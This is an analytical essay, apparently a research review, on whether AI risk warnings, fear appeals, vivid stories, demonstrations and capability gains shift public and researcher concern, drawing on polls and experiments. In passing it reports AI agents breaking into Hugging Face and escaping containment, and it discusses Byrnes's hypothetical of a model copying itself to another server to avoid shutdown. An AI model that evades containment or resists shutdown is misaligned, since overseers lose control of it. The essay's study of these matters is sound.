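Comparing answers to different questions can be even more misleading. In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, the negative share was 39%, but half of respondents were unsure or didn't answer. The negative share was therefore 18 points higher in October among all respondents, but among those who gave an opinion it was 58%, compared with 78% in September, so the figures could equally suggest a rise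 or a steep fall.

News reports of the polls amplified the message again. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent "serious harm", which the Straits Times headline changed to "disaster". Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll, in which people rated the size of the risk, not their fear. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so there is a majority only if those who answered "moderate" are included. People can also think a disaster is likely without being terrified of it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues.

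### Warnings or incidents?

News stories about the warnings usually also mentioned the attack, so the polls can't cleanly separate their effects. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison of August with September comes closest, because in August the attack was already public and Coxon had not yet resigned. If the 3-point rise was real, it is a rough measure of what the warnings added, though some people may have first heard about the attack from a story about Coxon.

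Comparisons over longer periods, which cover both the attack and the warnings, show little change. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62% said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Opinion seems to have become more negative earlier, since the March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already found that a growing number of people saw more harm than good.

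Opinion about AI does sometimes change, despite these steady results. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of voters who opposed using AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. That increase probably had little to do with Coxon or Hugging Face.

Britain may be an exception, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of warnings. However, the rise could have begun before that week.

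The American figures stayed steady even though 69% of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so lack of attention doesn't explain the steadiness. Many people already thought AI could threaten humanity, and asking them whether it could would not reveal any increase in their certainty. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out, for example if the warnings alarmed Democrats while Trump's talk of a hoax reassured Republicans.

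The warnings may instead have made AI seem more important without changing what people thought of it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes the media as agenda setters whose coverage matters most for new technologies that people have little experience with. CNA reported that by October AI had become a significant issue in the midterm election campaign. Politicians can also react to a warning without waiting for voters to change their minds, and several did so within four days of Coxon's resignation.

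The public's main fear differed from the researchers'. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

A third round of the survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would help measure the effect of the warnings. The centre put the same core questions to about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, so it has two baselines from before Coxon resigned.

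### Information cascades

Suppose ten researchers announce, one after another, whether they think an AI model is dangerous. Before any testing, the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each researcher has run one test, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each has heard the earlier announcements but hasn't seen the test results behind them.

The first two researchers' tests indicate danger, and both say so. The third researcher's test indicates that the model is safe, but she infers from the announcements that the two earlier tests indicated danger. Since two results outweigh one, she announces that the model is dangerous. The fourth researcher can learn nothing from her announcement, because she would have said the same whatever her test showed. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so all ten announce danger.

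This is an information cascade, which the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled in 1992. Each test that indicates danger should double the odds of danger. An outsider who mistakes the ten announcements for ten independent findings will double the odds ten times to get 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Only the first two announcements contained any information, so the right odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the model is safe, there is a one-in-nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two tests are both wrong and all ten researchers raise a false alarm.

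The error in this example arises because the researchers share their conclusions but keep their evidence private. If they had published their test results, everyone could have counted all ten. The error occurs even though nobody in the example is frightened or irrational.

A cascade can also spread calm. If the first two tests had looked reassuring, later researchers would have kept quiet about bad results. People may also stay silent to protect their reputations. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist. He called September "a bit of a dam break". Leahy is a campaigner, but the messages in Anthropic's company chat support his account. If he is right, many researchers who spoke up after Coxon already held those opinions, and the sudden burst of warnings is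 poor evidence that they copied Coxon.

### Bryan Cantrill's charge

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, thinks fear of extinction has spread from person to person with too little evidence behind it. In *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), he describes a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends went into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students switched off their computers and lost work, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters admitted they had made it up.

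Cantrill argues that the public has to trust experts on technology, so experts who spread fear abuse that trust. He thinks Coxon probably caught his fear from someone else. He writes that as more experts become frightened, their number "becomes its own kind of evidence" and drowns out those who disagree.

Cantrill also objects to the substance of the warnings. Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how they would happen, and is an expert on neither. Cantrill points out that engineering requires work in the physical world, which robots can't yet do, and that AI has only as much physical power as people give it. He wants a claim as extreme as human extinction to be backed by equally strong evidence.

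The conditions for a cascade existed. Staff at competing companies met at private dinners, talked in encrypted chats and signed so many open letters that some joked they had lost count. According to Cantrill, Coxon gave the figure of more than 10% first and Hubinger then agreed with it. Hubinger may have held that view for years, but anyone who counted their statements as two independent estimates would be making the same mistake as the outsider in the example.

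However, Cantrill offers no evidence about where Coxon's fear came from. Coxon told The New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made him more worried that models were developing faster than companies could control them. He also called his decision to leave "mostly a gradual emotional thing", which doesn't settle whether the emotion came from the incidents or from his colleagues. The comparison with the prank is also unfair in one respect, because OpenAI's models did break into another company, while the computer lab never had a virus.

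One could reply to Cantrill that insiders had seen evidence that outsiders had not. Company staff work with models before release and can read test records that never become public. If researchers at several companies had each been alarmed by the behaviour of their own company's models, their agreement would be strong evidence, but outsiders could not distinguish it from contagion.

This reply works best for claims about how models behave and how well their developers contain them, and less well for claims about extinction. Hubinger's estimate is about future systems, so no private test of current ones could have shown him the danger directly. The estimate depends on what those systems will be able to do and on how well society could defend itself against, say, an engineered disease. Working at an AI company gives a researcher some insight into future systems' abilities but little into society's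 defences. The incident that Coxon named had also been public for weeks, so outsiders could judge it too.

A researcher's alarm may come partly from evidence that outsiders lack and partly from her colleagues. For example, she might have seen a model evade its restrictions, and then taken her estimate of the probability of extinction from a colleague. She could help outsiders distinguish the two influences by describing what she saw. If her employer forbids that, she could still say when she first made her estimate and whether she had already heard anyone else's.

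## Do frightening messages and vivid demonstrations raise concern?

Because experimenters decide who gets a warning, they can separate its effect from that of the incident behind it, which polls could not do. Psychologists and campaigners have tried frightening text, vivid stories about victims, live argument and hands-on use of an AI system. These treatments differ in the information they give people as well as the feelings they provoke, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

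### Frightening text

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of fear most directly, in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article about AI. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

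The frightening article raised people's risk ratings the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the frightening article rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 27 people compared with about 6. Roniger found the same pattern in people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

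Support for policies followed a different pattern. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. That support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article also found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. The pattern makes sense because people can support a pause out of fear alone but have little reason to want a regulator they expect to fail.

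The experiment can't show that fear caused the changes. The hopeful article described efforts to make AI safer, which are a good reason to give a lower estimate of the risk. Roniger also used only one article for each emotional tone, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. She asked readers what they had felt, and her analysis pointed to fear as the main cause, but she could not assign feelings at random. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

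Some critics of existential warnings accept that these warnings raise concern, but object that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint at NeurIPS. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

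The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings, compared with the control group. A dash means the study contributed no figure to the comparison, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 3,000 Americans and Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
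| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Without it, about three of the 69 tests would be expected to come out significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect.

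The rise in perceived capability is hard to interpret because the question combined what AI can do with what it will do. Participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Experiments using a few headlines also can't show how years of warnings affect newspapers, research budgets or parliaments. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that existential warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself made the modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at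 the expense of present ones.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans between January and May 2026 to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. It made little or no difference among the 718 people who read neutral articles about AI. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, and these readers' views shifted substantially. Everyone answered questions shortly before and after reading, so some of the 97 may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, a single reading session could change people's answers even after three years of public warnings.

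A message can raise concern and still be a poor way to win political support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four short ones. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death. They did not test that explanation, and Roniger's results fit it only in part. Readers found her frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, as one would expect if they were resisting it, but it still raised their estimates of the risk the most. The two studies are compatible, because a ranking only compares messages, and the one ranked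 last might still alarm people who read it alone.

### Stories about one victim

Vividness is how concrete, easily pictured and emotionally striking a piece of information is. Psychologists have proposed two ways a vivid story might affect people more than a statistic.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a study of the identifiable-victim effect in language models, defines the effect as a tendency to give more to a specific person whose story is told than to a group that is suffering equally but described by statistics. A donor might send money for one named child after reading about her, yet ignore an appeal that mentions three million hungry children. The evidence for the effect is weaker than Raiyan suggests in calling it one of the most robust findings in moral psychology. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled earlier experiments in 2016, they found an average correlation of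 only about 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

The other is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous, although one crash barely changes the odds. Trippenbach and colleagues think this helps explain the public's strong reaction to reports of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Online searches for "AI regulation" rose from close to zero around the time of those reports.

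Only one large experiment on AI risks has compared stories about a single victim with statistics. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in numbers. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks, gave each person one story, and asked again.

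Concern rose after every story and ended slightly higher among people who had read about an individual. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (0.06 points, p = 0.016). The results are therefore stronger evidence that reading about an AI harm raises concern than that a victim's name and face add much.

Ward and colleagues also asked why the individual stories had more effect. Readers had rated them as more vivid (one chart's caption reverses this, apparently by mistake). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, attributed about 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness and almost nothing to whether the risk felt controllable. The remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the difference. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment controlled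 which stories people read but not how vivid they found them. A reader who was already alarmed may have rated her story as more vivid for that reason.

The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only story not taken from a real news report, so a harm can be persuasive even if it has not happened. But readers may have responded to the severity of the harm, since a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake.

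Some vivid messages fail to persuade. One of the least persuasive messages Trippenbach and colleagues tested had a narrator who found AI a good therapist until it made him doubt what was real. The message was concrete and personal, but many readers may not have believed it or recognised themselves in it.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested an extreme form of vividness by having people write stories about their own lives with help from an AI system. The stories were about cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the results apply only indirectly to AI risk. In the funding story, the writer needed a specialist doctor and had to wait 14 months because of cuts to training grants. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.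 The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect of writing about one's own life | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
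| Policy support, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Participants' sense that the risk was close increased by about the same amount in both experiments, but their support for policies to address it rose strongly only in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference because satellite security divides Americans less than science funding does, although they also used different policy questions in the two experiments. Stories about an AI catastrophe may likewise make it feel equally close to everyone but change policy preferences mainly among people who have not yet taken a side.

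### An evening of argument

In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard University. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his argument with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's risk estimates from before and after the event.

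Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys.

The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median is the middle person's answer, so it could jump 20 points even if only a few people near the middle moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

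The size of the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Gave a lower probability afterwards | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
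| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The other groups are more informative than the experts, because the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. Those groups began the evening with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. However, participants were asked about their familiarity only at the end, and someone who had just changed her mind might have decided in hindsight that she had known little.

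People who attend an event for a book with that title are also probably more worried than most, or more willing to be persuaded. By comparison, the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. No control group attended a different talk, and people who had just heard Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously.

Nobody measured the audience's emotions, so the event is better evidence about the effect of argument than about the effect of fear. The newcomers heard a case they had barely known before, along with some objections to it, and that alone was a reason to revise their estimates.

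### Using an AI system

When people used ChatGPT for ordinary work, they became less worried about AI in general. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) surveyed 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used it. The researchers asked a random 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

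The people who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs to AI or to a worker better with technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit some forms of it.

The affect heuristic predicts this result, since the vast majority of those who used the system found it useful. But getting help with an email is almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. The experiment therefore resembles the one in which students read only about the benefits of nuclear power, except that these participants experienced the benefit themselves.

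However, they were also more supportive of government-funded retraining and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other workers would need help.

The average also combines opposite changes in men and women. In the control group, 13% of women and 8% of men feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills. Among those told to use ChatGPT, 7% of women and 10% of men did. These percentages represent small numbers of people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

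The experiment is more than three years old and used tasks that ChatGPT did well in 2023. A programmer who watches an agent finish a week of her work may feel differently about her job. People who already had an account were also probably more open to the technology than the average Briton, and anyone who had tried it before had less to learn from the tasks.

Yoshua Bengio had the opposite reaction to the same product because it made him revise his forecast of when machines would reach human level. Most people in the experiment had no such forecast and were using the product to fix an email.

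### Showing people dangerous behaviour

No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether seeing a demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour changes how citizens or policymakers judge AI risk. This is a serious gap, because campaigners and officials already use such demonstrations.

In April 2026, members of Congress attended a closed-door session on "jailbroken" AI models, meaning models whose safeguards against harmful requests someone has removed or got around. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) shows that the organisers wanted to alarm the lawmakers about extremists' use of such models, but it includes no measurement of whether they succeeded.

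Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports on CivAI, which builds demonstrations of AI's dangers. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, used its training tool with election officials from all 15 Arizona counties. He said that more people were telling him, "Oh wow, I really get it now", and that seeing a deepfake of oneself changes a person. He may be right, but officials would probably say something similar out of politeness after any well-run session.

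*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which stories about AI were as persuasive to US state legislators as expert information. The experiment used text, so it leaves open whether watching a system misbehave would affect legislators more than reading about it.

The closest thing to a test of how a real dangerous event affects concern comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal Americans listened to a script about AI risk and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced them with an account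 of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the consultants reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

That suggests an incident can persuade people who discount what an AI executive says. However, Engagious published no figures, and it changed the script in other ways between the two rounds. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants also only heard about the attack. A recording of the agents at work might have provoked a stronger reaction, or the screens of text might have bored them.

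The July groups supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A demonstration might therefore make people more worried without changing which policies they support.

### Steven Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the risk of extinction is high, argues that demonstrations won't persuade many knowledgeable sceptics. Suppose a researcher shows an engineer a model that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. The engineer looks at the prompt and training data and says the model did this because the researcher had told it to pursue its goal at all costs. Nobody was hurt and she wasn't surprised, so she sees no reason to change her mind. Byrnes adds that the behaviour may seem obvious to her even if she couldn't have predicted it.

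The engineer's reasoning is sometimes correct. A demonstration is evidence of danger only if it is more likely to happen when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer and a newcomer each put the probability that such systems are dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The newcomer thinks a dangerous system would behave this way in 80% of tests and a safe one in 20%, so the demonstration quadruples her odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The engineer thinks that with this prompt either kind of system would behave this way 95% of the time, so her estimate stays at 10%.

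Her answer is reliable only if she really would have expected the behaviour. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. An engineer can guard against this bias by writing down a prediction before the demonstration. If she gave the behaviour a 10% chance and it happened, she can look back and see that she hadn't expected it.

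The experiments fit one prediction of Byrnes's argument, that people who know a subject well will change their minds less. This was true of the audience at Harvard. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study of science funding, personal stories raised policy support among people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on those who knew more. AI experts who read short warnings in Field's survey also hardly changed their views. However, none of these treatments was a demonstration, and a simpler explanation for all three results is that informed people had already heard most of the content.

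Demonstrations have also changed some experts' minds. Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, for example, changed theirs after chatbots surprised them. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument, which is about behaviour that experts find unsurprising. If he is right, a demonstration of an unexpected ability will persuade more experts than a demonstration of bad behaviour that follows from the AI's instructions.

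Surprising an expert is not enough to raise concern if the expert's confidence rests on something the demonstration doesn't address. One sceptic may think that powerful AI is a century away, another that companies would never release a dangerous system, and a third that engineers could always switch it off. Showing that a model lies in a laboratory test doesn't address any of these beliefs. The first sceptic would need evidence about capability, and the other two would need evidence about containment and the people responsible for it. Byrnes makes a similar point but still thinks demonstrations are worth trying because they may reach people who had not expected the behaviour.

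His argument is weaker against real incidents. A sceptic can't deny that something bad happened at Hugging Face, or that containment failed, which a contrived laboratory test can't show. But she can still say it was obvious that agents trained to break into computers would do so. Researchers could find out how common that response is by describing an unpublicised incident to experts up to the moment before the agents escaped, asking them what happened next, and then telling them the outcome.

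### How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long any of these treatments affects people's judgements of AI risk. Roniger, Hoes and Gilardi, and Ward and colleagues questioned people soon after they read the text. The Harvard audience answered on the same evening, and the British ChatGPT users in the same survey. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over a long period might have effects that can't be detected in a single session.

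Research on other political subjects suggests that some of the change could last. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported experiments in which people read a newspaper opinion article and answered questions immediately, after ten days and after a month. The effects shrank but lasted the full month. However, those articles argued for policies and weren't meant to frighten readers, and fear might fade faster than opinions about policy.

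Vivid stories may affect readers for longer than statistics do, because a victim is easier to remember than a percentage. If so, Ward and colleagues may have measured the difference when it was smallest, because they surveyed people just after reading, when everyone could remember what they had read. A second survey a month later would have tested this.

Changes in behaviour are equally uncertain. Readers of Roniger's frightening and hopeful articles were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months, but she did not follow up to ask whether they had.

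## Does concern rise when AI capability rises?

The experiments measured reactions within minutes of a warning. Finding out whether concern has followed AI's actual progress requires asking similar people the same question year after year. Pew Research Center has such a series for the American public, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has one for AI researchers. Forecasters have also repeatedly predicted when advanced AI will arrive.

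### Three tests of tracking

If concern tracks capability, it should pass three tests:

1. Timing: concern changes soon after capability does, and not before.
2. Size: a bigger advance brings a bigger change in concern.
3. Absence: concern stays where it is while capability stays where it is.

The timing test works best with surveys shortly before and after an advance, because other events between the surveys could also explain a change in concern. The size test needs at least two advances of different sizes. The absence test is the hardest to run, because the best models have kept improving throughout the period. The nearest substitute is a time when progress was slow, such as the one on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 in June 2024), when scores rose about 3 points a year. Scores then rose roughly 16 or 17 points a year, to 150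 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

So if concern followed the index, it should have risen slowly in the year after GPT-4 and much faster after mid-2024.

### The American public

Pew Research Center has been asking Americans its question about excitement and concern over AI in daily life since 2021.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Best index score by then |
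|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | Below 125.8 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | Below 125.8 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 125.8 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | About 130 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Between 130 and 150 |

Concern jumped once, by 14 points in less than eight months, then stayed flat for almost two years, including the period after mid-2024 when the capability index was climbing about five times as fast as before. The size of the changes in concern therefore did not match the size of the changes in capability.

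The timing test gives a more ambiguous result, because capability and publicity both rose between the December 2022 and summer 2023 surveys. GPT-4 came out in that period and was a large advance on the model behind the first ChatGPT, but there was also enormous publicity about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Emily Öhman and Johanna Björklund, studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. It found that media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch and that articles linked AI more closely with danger. Between the two surveys, thousands of people also signed a public letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

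The December 2022 survey helps a little to separate these causes. ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks, and most Americans had not yet heard much about it. Concern was only one point higher than a year earlier, which suggests that a new capability has little effect on public opinion until people hear about it or use it. The survey can't show whether people later reacted to what GPT-4 could do or to what they read about it.

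Growing awareness doesn't fully explain the rise in concern either. In August 2023, Pew reported that concern had risen by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. If awareness alone had caused the rise, concern within each group should have stayed about the same.

Publicity explains the flat years better than capability does, because people can discover chatbots only once. But Pew's question, like the autumn polls, can't show whether people who were already concerned became more worried. The other half of the public could still have switched to "more concerned", and on balance they didn't.

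The question is also about daily life, so people may have answered it with jobs or fake videos in mind. But answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question about the future of humankind also changed little between August 2025 and October 2026, while the index rose by 17 points.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and has drawn them from six venues since 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey, which was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026.

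Most of the questions have stayed the same. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The table combines that paper's figures with figures for the latest survey from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

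| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year when machine intelligence becomes 50% likely | Extinction or disempowerment: median | Extinction or disempowerment: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked | Not asked |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

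The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

#### From 2022 to 2023

The 2022 survey closed four months before ChatGPT came out. By October 2023, researchers expected machine intelligence 13 years sooner, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment hadn't changed. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a rise of three or four points in the mean could have gone unnoticed. However, nearly everyone answered a similar question about the chance that machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put the chance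 at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

Neither question had a deadline, so these researchers could have reacted to the advance without changing their answers. Suppose a researcher is sure that machine intelligence will arrive one day, and gives it a 5% chance of ending in disaster whenever it comes. After seeing ChatGPT, she raises her estimate of the chance that it will arrive by 2047 from 35% to 50%. Her probability of a disaster from machines built by 2047 then rises from 1.75% to 2.5%. Her answer to AI Impacts is still 5%, because AI Impacts asked about all of the future.

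AI Impacts asked some researchers a version of the question with a 100-year limit in 2023, but not in 2022, so we can't tell whether the answers changed. They might not have changed much anyway, because 2047 and 2060 are both well within a century.

If such machines arrive earlier, people have less time to learn how to control them, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But there were also reasons to lower it, since the new chatbots were unexpectedly good at understanding what people meant and governments had begun to discuss regulation. A flat median is compatible with researchers having weighed all this carefully, but also with their having chosen 5% because it seemed suitably small.

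#### From 2023 to 2024

In the fourth survey, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in answers can make the median jump this much, as with the Harvard audience. Hardly anyone answers 7% or 8%, so the median moves straight to 10% once more than half of researchers say 10% or more.

AI Impacts used three versions of the question, and Portfolio reports that 51% of all respondents to them in 2024 gave at least 10%. The 2023 figures for the three versions average about 47%, weighted by the number of people who answered each. This rise of about four percentage points was enough to double the median. The mean across all three versions rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The shift is small, but it is probably more than sampling error if AI Impacts divided the versions among respondents in similar proportions both times.

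Larger revisions to the expected dates did not come with larger rises in estimated risk. The largest revision, 13 years, came with no rise, while one of only five years came with a modest rise. A delayed reaction might explain this. Yoshua Bengio understood the argument for catastrophic risk years before it troubled him, and other researchers may also have needed time. This is only a guess, because there are just two changes to compare.

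Other answers in the same surveys didn't follow the median upwards:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion deserves substantial or extreme concern | 79% | 77% |
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 70% | 72% |
| Slower progress would make them most optimistic | 35% | 34% |
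| Faster progress would make them most optimistic | 38% | 34% |

Ratings of concern fell slightly, while the estimated probability of extinction rose slightly. Overall support for slower progress was flat, but the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Someone describing "expert concern" from just one of these rows could report a rise, a fall or no change.

The biggest shift in attitudes happened earlier, between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date came forward by only one year. The share of researchers who wanted a higher priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68%, and the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. AI improved a great deal in those six years, so the shift may have been a response to capability, but researchers had also heard much more about safety by 2022.

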